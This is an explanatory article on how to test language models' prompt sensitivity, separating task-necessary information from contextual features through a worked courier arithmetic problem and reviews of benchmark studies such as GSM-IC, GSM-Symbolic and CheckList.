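# Separating Task-Necessary Information from Contextual Features in Tests of Prompt Sensitivity

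## What prompt sensitivity is and why its source matters

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to estimate how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. The prompt is the text that a user, or a program acting for a user, gives the model to continue. It may include a question, instructions, background documents and worked examples of the task. Most users cannot change the model itself, so they influence its answers almost entirely through the prompt.

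Prompt sensitivity is the extent to which a model's answers change when its prompt changes. Some papers define the term more narrowly. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large changes in performance caused by paraphrasing a request. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's model series, also reserves it for equivalent tasks, and uses "specification fragility" for the wider problems caused by incomplete or ambiguous task descriptions. The broad definition has a practical advantage because an experimenter who sees two answers differ does not yet know whether the two prompts were equivalent.

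### One problem and three kinds of edit

A small arithmetic problem is enough to show the distinctions.

> A courier charges \$4 per parcel plus a \$10 call-out fee. Mara sends 6 parcels. How much does she pay?

Six parcels at \$4 each come to \$24, and the fee brings the total to \$34. Task-necessary information is the facts, definitions and instructions that a competent solver needs to determine the correct answer. Here it consists of the price per parcel, the fee, the number of parcels and the question itself. A contextual feature is anything in the prompt that can change without changing the correct answer, such as Mara's name. Tone, layout and unrelated text are usually contextual features too.

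| Edit | Example | Correct answer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context edit | Rename Mara, or add "Two parcels are blue." | \$34, as before |
| Necessary edit | Add "Two parcels travel free." | \$26 |
| Removal edit | Delete the amount of the fee, leaving "plus a call-out fee" | Nobody can determine it |

A context edit changes only contextual features and leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, uses much the same criterion, that a harmless edit must not change the expected answer or remove information a solver needs. The second condition is necessary because the answer key is still \$34 after a removal edit, so checking the key alone would let an unsolvable problem through.

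A necessary edit changes task-necessary information so that a different answer becomes correct. The sentences about blue parcels and free parcels have the same length, the same place in the prompt and nearly the same grammar, but only the one about free parcels affects the correct answer. Whether a sentence matters depends on the task as well as the wording. If the courier charged by colour, the sentence about blue parcels would affect the answer too.

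The removal edit deletes task-necessary information so that no solver can determine the answer. In the courier problem, this works only if the prompt still mentions a fee. Deleting the whole phrase "plus a \$10 call-out fee" leaves a complete problem with the answer \$24, so that deletion is a necessary edit. If only the amount is deleted, the prompt is underspecified, meaning that it omits something the solver needs and several incompatible answers remain reasonable. A good reply would then be "\$24 plus the fee" or a question about the size of the fee.

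*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) compared how code-writing models respond to complete and incomplete task descriptions. Missing detail made the models' answers less consistent on average, but on a large fraction of the incomplete tasks the models still settled on a single interpretation, and their answers gave no sign that the description was incomplete. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore poor evidence that a prompt was complete.

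### Three explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose a model answers \$34 to the courier problem, then answers \$24 after someone rewrites the prompt for a new website. The second answer is a deviation, meaning that it differs from the correct answer or, if the task has no correct answer, from the answer given to an equivalent prompt.

Perhaps the rewrite lost information because an editor cut the "\$10" to shorten the text, and the model added up the remaining amounts. A person given the same text could not have reached \$34 either.

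The rewritten prompt may still contain all the necessary information, and the model may have been influenced by an irrelevant detail. If the rewrite only added that two parcels are blue, and the answer changed to \$26, a reasonable guess is that the model treated the blue parcels as exempt from the charge, which would bring Mara's total to \$26.

The rewrite may also have made no difference. The software that runs a model often picks each next word at random, weighted by the model's probability estimates, so the same prompt, run twenty times, might produce eighteen answers of \$34 and two of \$24. An experimenter who ran each version once and got \$34 from one and \$24 from the other would wrongly attribute the difference to the rewrite.

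A wrong answer rarely reveals its own cause. A reply of \$24 could mean that the rewritten prompt left out the fee, that an added detail distracted the model, or that random sampling happened to produce an error. One careless rewrite can also both drop a number and add a distraction. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) make a related point about the whole field, that knowing a model is sensitive to its prompt does not explain what kind of change in behaviour took place. They study whether a prompt moves a model towards a particular judgment or a particular kind of evidence, but the point also applies to the cause of an error.

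### The formatting experiments of 2023

Prompt sensitivity became a prominent subject through a finding about punctuation and spacing. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from a public collection. They changed the mark between a label such as "Answer" and the text after it, the spacing, the capitalization, and the numbering style for lists of options, while keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. All these changes were context edits by design. For each task, they drew 10 formats at random, measured accuracy under each, and calculated the difference between the best and the worst, which they call the spread.

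The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model from Meta. In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype, and deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so the format with colons pushed the model towards wrong options with some regularity.

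Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the true spread. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats per task, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4. The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples, and after extra training in following instructions.

How much of this variation came from the models themselves is debatable. Hua and colleagues, who tested mostly later models, found that much of it disappears when a grader judges what an answer means instead of matching its exact form or comparing the probabilities of the options. Models from 2026 also seem much less sensitive on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long runs of meaningless text before benchmark questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points, although some individual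 answers still changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

That steadiness depends on the kind of edit. Romanou and colleagues made four kinds of harmless change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, recorded the worst drop in accuracy within each kind, and averaged the results. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.5 points, GPT-5 lost 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6. Word-level changes, such as typing errors and odd spacing, caused larger worst drops of 9.3 points for GPT-5 and 6.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore cope with nonsense in front of a question but do worse when the question itself contains errors. Each drop is a worst case from a single run, so random variation accounts for an unknown part of it.

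### Different sources, different remedies

Missing information is a fault of the prompt, and the prompt's writer can fix it, in this case by putting the \$10 back. Such omissions may explain much of what looks like fragility. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) attributes a significant portion of the reported sensitivity to prompts that left out instructions.

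Sensitivity to context is a fault of the model, and the writer of the prompt can do much less about it. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model may not suit another, so the writer has to search for a good format again with each new model. They also tested whether a series of small changes moves accuracy in a consistent direction. They built sequences of three formats, each one small change away from the one before, and counted how often accuracy rose or fell steadily along the sequence. It did so in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three formats were in random order. The result of one small change therefore gives a writer little guidance about the next.

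Context sensitivity also undermines comparisons between models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, but whoever runs it must choose how to format them. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B and found a probability of about 14% that a lead of at least 2 points under one format became a deficit of at least 2 points under another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so someone who saw only one of them could have had good statistical grounds for the wrong general conclusion. Romanou and colleagues report that a single harmless edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure can make the problem look worse than it is because it includes swaps between nearly equal models, but published rankings often depend on gaps that small.

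Sclar and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a range of scores over plausible formats. They make an exception for people who build a product on one model and have found a format that works well enough. This seems right, because these people need the product to work and aren't ranking models.

An experimenter who confuses the two sources can also draw the wrong conclusion about models. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on reworded benchmark questions. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average, while rearranging the grammar lowered them by 1.6. They infer that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract competence in language. One of their examples gives some reason to doubt this. The question is about the psychologist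 Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the rewording changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Because "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, the rewording removed the term that the question tests, though a resourceful student could still work out the answer from the words' meaning.

If many questions lost a technical term in this way, part of the 7.7-point drop reflects missing information. Rearranging the grammar leaves the terms in place, which would help explain why it caused a smaller drop. A single example cannot show how common the problem is, and Kostić and colleagues told the model that produced the synonyms to preserve specialist terminology. The average drop is compatible with both readings, but one suggests training the models differently and the other suggests writing better test questions.

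### Where the two-sided test comes from

A program that replied "\$34" to every prompt would pass every context edit to the courier problem, but it would fail if the problem were changed so that two parcels travelled free. A test of stability alone gives a high score to a model that ignores the prompt. A sound test therefore measures both invariance, which is keeping the same answer after a context edit, and responsiveness, which is changing the answer after a necessary edit.

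CheckList, a method introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), began the practice of testing language software both for outputs that should stay the same and for outputs that should change. It was adapted from metamorphic tests in software engineering, which check whether a program's outputs for two related inputs relate to each other as they should. These tests can work even when nobody knows the correct output for either input. CheckList has two tests of this kind. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, while a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction.

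Ribeiro and colleagues tried both on commercial software that rates the sentiment of text, using customers' messages to airlines. Swapping one place name for another should not affect the sentiment, but Google's service assigned a different label in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a message more positive, but the same service raised its score by more than a set margin in 34.6% of cases.

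A second task shows more clearly why one test cannot replace the other. Two smaller language models, BERT and RoBERTa, classified pairs of questions as duplicates or non-duplicates. When the experimenters replaced a person's name with the same new name in both questions, the correct answer stayed the same, but the models changed their answers 11.8% and 9.4% of the time. When the experimenters changed a name in only one question of a duplicate pair, the questions were no longer duplicates, but the models still classified them as duplicates in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases. Both models had an accuracy of about 91% on the ordinary test set. An evaluator who ran only the invariance test would have thought the models fairly reliable with names, although part of that stability may have come from giving too little weight to names.

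A directional test can be less strict than the courier problem. A model can pass a sentiment test as long as the predicted sentiment does not rise, but when two parcels are delivered free, the courier problem has only one correct answer, \$26. CheckList also has no separate test type for the removal edit, after which a model should neither keep its old answer nor settle on a new one.

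## List what a solver needs to reach the correct answer

To tell a context edit from a necessary edit, an experimenter first has to list what a solver needs. Making the list takes four steps: writing down the question and the rule that determines its answer, listing every item in the prompt, checking each item separately, and then checking the list as a whole.

The rule comes first because it determines which answers are correct. In the courier problem, the rule is that Mara pays the price per parcel times the number of parcels, plus the fee. In a film review sorting task, the rule might be that the correct label is the one most annotators chose. If nobody can state such a rule, the task has no agreed answer and needs a different method.

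### Check whether each item is necessary

An item is any part of the prompt that can be changed separately, such as a number, a name, a definition or an instruction. An item is necessary if at least one change to it, with everything else held fixed, would change the correct answer.

| Item | Trial change | Correct answer afterwards | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "\$4 per parcel" | \$5 per parcel | \$40 | Necessary |
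| "\$10 call-out fee" | \$12 call-out fee | \$36 | Necessary |
| "6 parcels" | 7 parcels | \$38 | Necessary |
| "How much does she pay?" | "How much does she pay before the fee?" | \$24 | Necessary |
| "Mara" | "Nadia" | \$34 | Contextual |
| "A courier" | "A delivery firm" | \$34 | Contextual |

One change that leaves the answer the same does not prove that an item is contextual. Suppose the question were whether Mara pays more than \$30. Cutting the fee to \$8 would bring the total to \$32 and leave the answer at "yes", but cutting it to \$5 would bring the total to \$29 and change the answer to "no". Trying a large change as well as a small one can reveal this dependence. If the prompt gives the same fact twice, both mentions have to change, because changing only one creates a contradiction.

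Deleting an item to see whether the problem becomes unsolvable can miss information that the solver needs. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a premise as essential if the full problem has exactly one valid answer and the problem without that premise does not. This definition suits the paper's aim of building unsolvable problems, but it is too narrow for a complete list. It would exclude the whole phrase about the courier's fee, because the problem remains solvable without it, even though the answer depends on it. Some numbers are also dispensable, so when Fan and colleagues deleted one number at random from school arithmetic questions, people had to check the results and discard the questions that were still solvable.

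Whether the solver needs an item can also change from one question to the next. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which the solver knows only that an animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Telling all four apart requires knowing whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. But if it has gills, it must be the shark, and the solver doesn't need the other two facts. An experimenter who generates many questions from one template should therefore repeat the check for each question.

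### Check whether the list is sufficient

The next step is to give a competent person only the items marked necessary and see whether the answer follows. This can reveal a fact that the prompt never contained, which checking items one by one cannot. Given the four necessary items of the courier problem, most people will reply \$34. A careful person might ask whether the courier collected all six parcels in one visit, since a call-out fee is normally charged per visit. That information is missing from the original problem.

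A program can do this check if the task reduces to equations or logical rules. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) describes a problem as a set of variables, a set of constraints that connect them, and a target variable to solve for. A set of variables is sufficient if their values, together with what the problem states, determine the target. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The equation is $y = x_0 - x_1$ with $x_1 = 1$, so the missing value is $x_0$, the number she started with. The program can find $x_0$ by searching backwards from the target through every variable the target depends on, until it reaches one without a value.

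Huang and colleagues extend this to problems that lack several facts at once. They define the answer as known when every situation compatible with the given information leads to the same answer. In a courier problem that omits the fee, the answer is not known because fees of \$5 and \$10 both fit the text but give different answers, \$29 and \$34.

A language model is a poor substitute for the person or the program, because it can answer correctly without enough information. When Huang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model only the opening details of clinical cases and made it choose an option, it was right in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full details. So they wrote their own tests as groups of problems that share the same opening information but have different hidden answers, which means that always guessing the most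 likely answer fails on most of the group. This also helps with human solvers, who can guess too.

Models also make unreliable lists. Huang and colleagues tested models on logic puzzles with missing facts. The models almost never judged a puzzle complete, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to pick out the missing facts, no model named exactly the right pair in more than 40% of puzzles. A model's list may still help find items that a person overlooked, as long as someone else checks it.

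Studies of human decision-making have the same problem. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show people deciding badly only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best decision from the information provided. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and another 4 were not described in enough detail to tell.

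### The list depends on the question

Whether a solver needs an item depends on the question, and this is clearest when a language model acts as a judge, grading a text against some criterion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies an edit by whether it changes the correct verdict under the criterion in use. Rewriting a scientific claim in a more formal register is a context edit if the judge has to decide whether the claim goes beyond its evidence, but a necessary edit if the judge has to assess the tone.

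The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the claim either. Changing "some patients" to "all patients" replaces one word and may turn a justified claim into an unjustified one, while a rewritten paragraph may make the same claim as the original. Hedges such as "may" are especially easy to misjudge because they look like matters of tone. Removing one makes a claim more definite, so Chen and colleagues left hedging out of their list of harmless edits.

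Classifying an edit therefore requires the question as well as the text. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict, because using a model would have meant testing models against model-generated labels.

### Items that are easy to misfile

A solver needs to know which labels are allowed. If the scoring program accepts only "positive" and "negative", a model that calls a review "favourable" gets no credit even though it has understood the review. Pecher and colleagues compared minimal prompts with prompts that stated the task and the possible labels, using ten versions of each. On film reviews, the basic version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote an acceptable and correct label 4.1% of the time with the minimal prompts and 72.7% with the fuller ones. Much of the difference arose because models given a minimal prompt tended to keep writing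 about the film. The fuller prompts added both the instruction and the labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. When the experimenters compared the probabilities of the labels instead of reading the generated text, the fuller prompts lowered accuracy on a set of news articles.

A solver needs category definitions whenever the category names are ambiguous. A report on a phone maker's profits could go under "business" or "technology", and the solver can't tell which is correct without a definition. For a football result, the name "sports" is enough. Researchers who classify texts usually keep the definitions in a codebook, and an experimenter can list its components and vary each one separately.

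The required output format is easy to confuse with the prompt's own format. Whether the prompt puts a colon after "Question" is contextual. An instruction to reply with only a number is necessary if the scoring program would reject "thirty-four dollars", but contextual if a human reader would accept either form. The experimenter should therefore record the scoring rule next to the list. For a similar reason, Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants the possible responses and how the researchers will score them.

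Background knowledge causes the most trouble because it appears nowhere in the prompt. No list can include everything a solver knows, and the courier problem rightly takes arithmetic for granted. But as Hullman and colleagues point out, researchers who rely on unstated knowledge also end up testing whether participants share their assumptions. Researchers can guard against this by writing down who the competent solver is, such as an adult who can do arithmetic or a nurse with experience of emergency care, and what that person may be assumed to know. Any other information the solver needs goes into the prompt. If the task itself tests knowledge, as a chemistry exam does, the person who checks sufficiency needs to know the subject.

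### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

A request can fail a sufficiency check for two reasons, which need different fixes. An ambiguous request has several readings, so it is unclear which question to answer. An underspecified request asks a clear question but omits facts needed to answer it. Li and colleagues place ambiguity at the stage where a solver translates the request into a problem, and underspecification at the stage where the solver solves it.

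"What does Mara pay for delivery?" is ambiguous because it could mean the whole bill, \$34, or only the charge for the parcels, \$24. Rewording the question would fix this, but adding facts about the courier would not. If the question is clear but the amount of the fee is missing, only supplying that number will help.

Underspecification is harder to notice than ambiguity. Huang and colleagues observe that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, while nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing. To tell the two problems apart, an experimenter can write out each plausible reading as a full question and check whether each has exactly one answer. Some requests are both ambiguous and underspecified. For these, it makes sense to decide which question is meant before listing the facts a solver needs, since those facts depend on the question.

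### Record doubtful items and test them both ways

Some items, such as the number of visits in the courier problem, are still hard to classify after these checks. Most readers assume a single visit, which makes the number ordinary background knowledge. But a strict reader could say that the prompt omits a necessary fact, because six separate visits would cost \$84.

Such an item should be listed as doubtful, with the reason for the doubt and the correct answer under each view. The experimenter then writes two versions of the prompt, one with "in one visit" and one without, and tests the model on both. If the model answers \$34 equally often, the classification makes no practical difference. If it does worse without the phrase, the extra errors count as the result of missing information on the strict view and as sensitivity to wording on the relaxed one, and the experimenter should report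 the result under both. When the item is irrelevant to the purpose of the test, stating it in every version is simpler.

### What happens when prompts omit requirements

Many practical tasks, such as giving travel advice, have no single correct reply, but the requirements for a good reply can be listed in much the same way. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when prompts leave out such requirements, using travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code as tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find requirements by extracting them from published prompts, brainstorming likely failures and analysing the mistakes of smaller models. Three people per task then marked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept those marked by at least one person, which left 20 per task. One requirement was that travel advice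 should mention any visa rules for the destination.

One vote in three is a low threshold, and reasonable developers could disagree about many of the 60 requirements. Such a requirement becomes necessary only when someone decides to score replies by it.

Yang and colleagues compared stated with unstated requirements by arranging each task's 20 requirements in a circle and writing prompts that each stated ten consecutive ones, so every requirement appeared equally often. A short program or a language model checked every reply against all 20 requirements, stated or not. The language model's checks agreed with human judgment 95.6% of the time on average.

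When the prompt left out a requirement, replies met it less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 41.1% of cases, however, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning about the weather.

The list should include any requirement that the scoring depends on, even one the model already meets without being told, because the model may not keep meeting it. The share of replies that met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model with a newer one from the same family, success fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

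Putting the whole list into the prompt can also make models miss more requirements. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Experimenters who compare prompts should still keep the number of stated requirements equal, since a model may otherwise do worse on the fuller prompt simply because it has more instructions to follow.

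## Write the edited prompts

An experimenter can use the list of necessary items to determine what each edit may change. The table shows the usual methods applied to the courier problem, whose correct answer is \$34.

| Method | Example | Kind of edit | Useful for testing | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | Put the question on its own line | Context | Reaction to form alone | Layout sometimes carries meaning |
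| Synonyms | "Parcels" becomes "packages" | Context | Reliance on particular words | Loss of a technical term |
| Syntax | "It is Mara who sends 6 parcels" | Context | Reliance on sentence structure | A pronoun may point to something else |
| Reordering | State the fee before the price per parcel | Context | Reliance on position | Some events have to stay in order |
| Names | "Mara" becomes "Nadia" | Context | Memory of a published question | Some names carry information |
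| Irrelevant text | Add "Two parcels are blue." | Context | Distraction | Readers may think it matters |
| Quantities or conditions | Add "Two parcels travel free." | Necessary | Responsiveness | The new problem may be harder |
| Deletion | Delete the amount of the fee | Removal | Whether the model notices a gap | The problem may remain solvable |

### Layout, order and wording

A program can change a prompt's layout by swapping fixed strings, so it can produce thousands of variants without altering a word. Layout edits are therefore the cleanest test of whether form alone affects a model's output. They are unsafe only where layout affects meaning, as indentation does in Python code.

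Reordering is safe when order carries no meaning, as with the members of a set. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven open models whether a given word or number belonged to a set of three or four, and tried every order of the members. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%, but reordering still changed some answers. Llama 3.3 70B correctly replied that "East" is not in the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades), but answered incorrectly when "Clubs" and "Spades" were swapped. Stories can be reordered less freely: in the courier problem, the two charges can swap places, but "How much does she pay?" has to come after Mara's name.

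Synonym and syntax edits take more work because they depend on the sentence's meaning or grammar. Kostić and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B for both. For synonyms, the model rewrote the whole question and listed the words it had replaced, so a person can check the list for lost terms. For syntax, a parser first identified the subject, object and other parts of each sentence. Fixed rules then determined which rearrangements were possible, such as changing active voice to passive, and the model carried out one of them.

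On MMLU, their synonym edits lowered scores by 7.7 points and their syntax edits by 1.6, but the gap was smaller on their other two tasks. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, synonym edits lowered a score for word overlap with the correct answer by 3.4 points and syntax edits by 2.7. On AMEGA, a set of 20 clinical cases with open questions and up to 50 points per case, the drops were 1.25 and 0.54 points. The instructions for the SQuAD synonym edits protected the words of the answer, while the MMLU edits had no such safeguard for the answer options. This fits the suspicion that lost technical terms caused part of the MMLU drop, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

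Scores can drop a lot without changing the ranking much. On MMLU, synonyms lowered the scores of 19 of the 23 models by between 7 and about 10 points, so the order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical order). On SQuAD and AMEGA, scores fell less but the order changed more, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, perhaps because many of the models started with nearly equal scores.

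Kostić and colleagues also found that synonym substitutions lowered larger models' scores more than smaller models' on MMLU, but less on the other two tasks. The MMLU result may partly be a floor effect. The two weakest models scored 13% and 26% on the original questions, where guessing gives about 25%, so they had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

### One irrelevant sentence: GSM-IC

Researchers mainly use arithmetic word problems to test the effect of irrelevant text, because the answer follows from the stated numbers and anyone can check whether an edit changes it. They usually start with GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school-level questions.

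Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, turned 100 of these questions into a benchmark called GSM-IC by adding one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the final question. They varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether the person it mentioned was a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and whether its number was close in size to the problem's own numbers. The combinations gave 58,052 prompts, of which they tested a random 4,000.

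The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted with one example worked out step by step. It solved 95.0% of the original questions but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. The topic of the added sentence had the largest effect, with accuracy at 80.7% for off-topic sentences, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% for on-topic ones. Mentioning a relative or neighbour instead of a stranger lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and using a number similar in size to those in the question lowered it by about 4.

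The 95.0% is slightly inflated because Shi and colleagues picked questions that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Some of the drop might therefore have occurred with any edit. Comparing on-topic with off-topic sentences avoids this problem because both kinds were added to the same questions.

Shi and colleagues also report that the model solved every version they tried for only 6% of the questions. This measure is harsh because each question had about 40 versions. A model that solved each version 97% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all 40 versions for only about 30% of the questions.

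One of their examples shows how an irrelevant sentence can still confuse a careful reader. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. In the added sentence, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago. This doesn't change Jessica's age, but it means that Claire's father was 14 when Claire was born, and a solver might reasonably suspect they had misread the problem. Added text should therefore be plausible as well as irrelevant.

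### Matched controls

Adding a sentence makes the prompt longer, moves the question further from the facts, and introduces another number. If accuracy falls, a comparison with the original prompt cannot show which change was responsible. A matched control is a second edited prompt whose edit matches the first in length, form and position and differs only in the property under test.

| Sentence added to the courier problem | Correct answer |
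| --- | --- |
| None | \$34 |
| "Two neighbours are tall." | \$34 |
| "Two parcels are blue." | \$34 |
| "Two parcels travel free." | \$26 |

If the sentence about neighbours lowers accuracy, the model has trouble with any extra sentence that contains a number. If the sentence about blue parcels lowers accuracy further, the model has more trouble when the extra sentence is on topic. The last two sentences test whether the model can tell a relevant fact from an irrelevant one.

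Removal edits need controls as well. Deleting "\$10" also shortens the sentence, while replacing it with "standard" removes the amount but keeps the length and grammar. A prompt that keeps "\$10" but omits "call-out" can serve as a further control, because the task doesn't require that word. If the model becomes equally hesitant in both cases, it is probably reacting to the altered wording and not to the missing amount.

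The same principle applies to longer texts. If the informative text is a page from a company's website, the control should be a page of similar length from a similar site. Real but unrelated pages are good for estimating effects in everyday use, because they resemble what a search tool might put into a prompt. Meaningless strings isolate the effect of length, because they contain nothing to misunderstand. On-topic distractors are the hardest to write, but they best test whether a model can judge relevance.

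How the experimenter selects the irrelevant text also matters. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for unrelated opening instructions that change a model's accuracy. A model wrote 24 instructions on topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words connected with the task. The researchers tested the rest, kept the best five, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. With the winning instructions, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, against 59.8% with a standard instruction to reason step by step. Searches with the opposite goal found instructions that made models pick wrong answers. These results show how much irrelevant text can change a model's accuracy, but estimating the typical effect requires text that nobody chose for its effect.

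### New names, numbers and remarks: GSM-Symbolic

In the Apple paper *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates instead of single edited questions. They took 100 GSM8K questions, marked the names and numbers in each as variables, and set conditions to keep the questions sensible, such as a whole-number answer. A program then filled each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions with known answers. They tested 25 models.

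When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the questions, which is a context edit, accuracy stayed fairly close to that on the originals. When they changed the numbers, which is a necessary edit, accuracy fell further and varied more from one set of 100 questions to the next. They suggested that the models were matching questions to similar ones from their training data instead of reasoning. Templates can detect this well because a model that has memorized a published question and its answer will fail once the numbers change.

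GSM-Symbolic also added conditions to its questions. In one question, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs \$31. One longer version adds a cheaper rate after 25 minutes, which lowers the price to \$24. Another also adds a 25% discount on bills above \$10, which lowers it to \$18. With two added conditions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, stayed above 90%. The longer versions also moved the call from a phone booth to a hotel room. This probably didn't affect the results, but a strict design would have changed only the conditions.

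The most widely discussed part of the paper is a variant called GSM-NoOp, which adds a remark that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

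| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Added remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logic. Critics have objected to both halves of the evidence, since new numbers can make a problem harder and a remark that the experimenters consider irrelevant may look relevant to a sensible reader.

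### New numbers can make the arithmetic harder

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, examined the template that the paper prints as an example. In the original question, a child receives 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals and 9 are stacking rings, and the solver has to work out how many of the rest are bouncy balls (all 14). The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200, so it cannot reproduce the original question.

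To see how much this might matter, they tested two small models on plain additions of various sizes and used the results to estimate how often each model would get all three sums in the toy question right. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters as large as the model's full 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, so they show only that harder sums could explain a drop in some models.

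Ivanova and her co-authors also tested whether the drops were larger than chance would produce. With 100 original questions, a score of 88% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 93%. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no statistically significant difference. When they compared small groups of unrelated models, they found weak evidence of a general decline. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* later re-evaluated 20 open models with a method that allows for differences between individual questions. It also describes many of the reported drops as statistically weak, and attributes part of them to biases in the dataset.

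In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Over a four-step solution with independent errors, that gap would grow to about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by about 8. For this model at least, arithmetic errors seem to explain only a minor part of the drop.

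They accept that their results are not significant under the statistical assumptions of Ivanova and her co-authors, but reject those assumptions. In their view, a solver who understands a question should answer it correctly whatever names it uses, so even occasional failures after a name change count against the model. This argument is stronger for names than for numbers, because changing a name doesn't change the arithmetic. But it is little help in determining how often such failures occur, or whether they have anything to do with names in particular.

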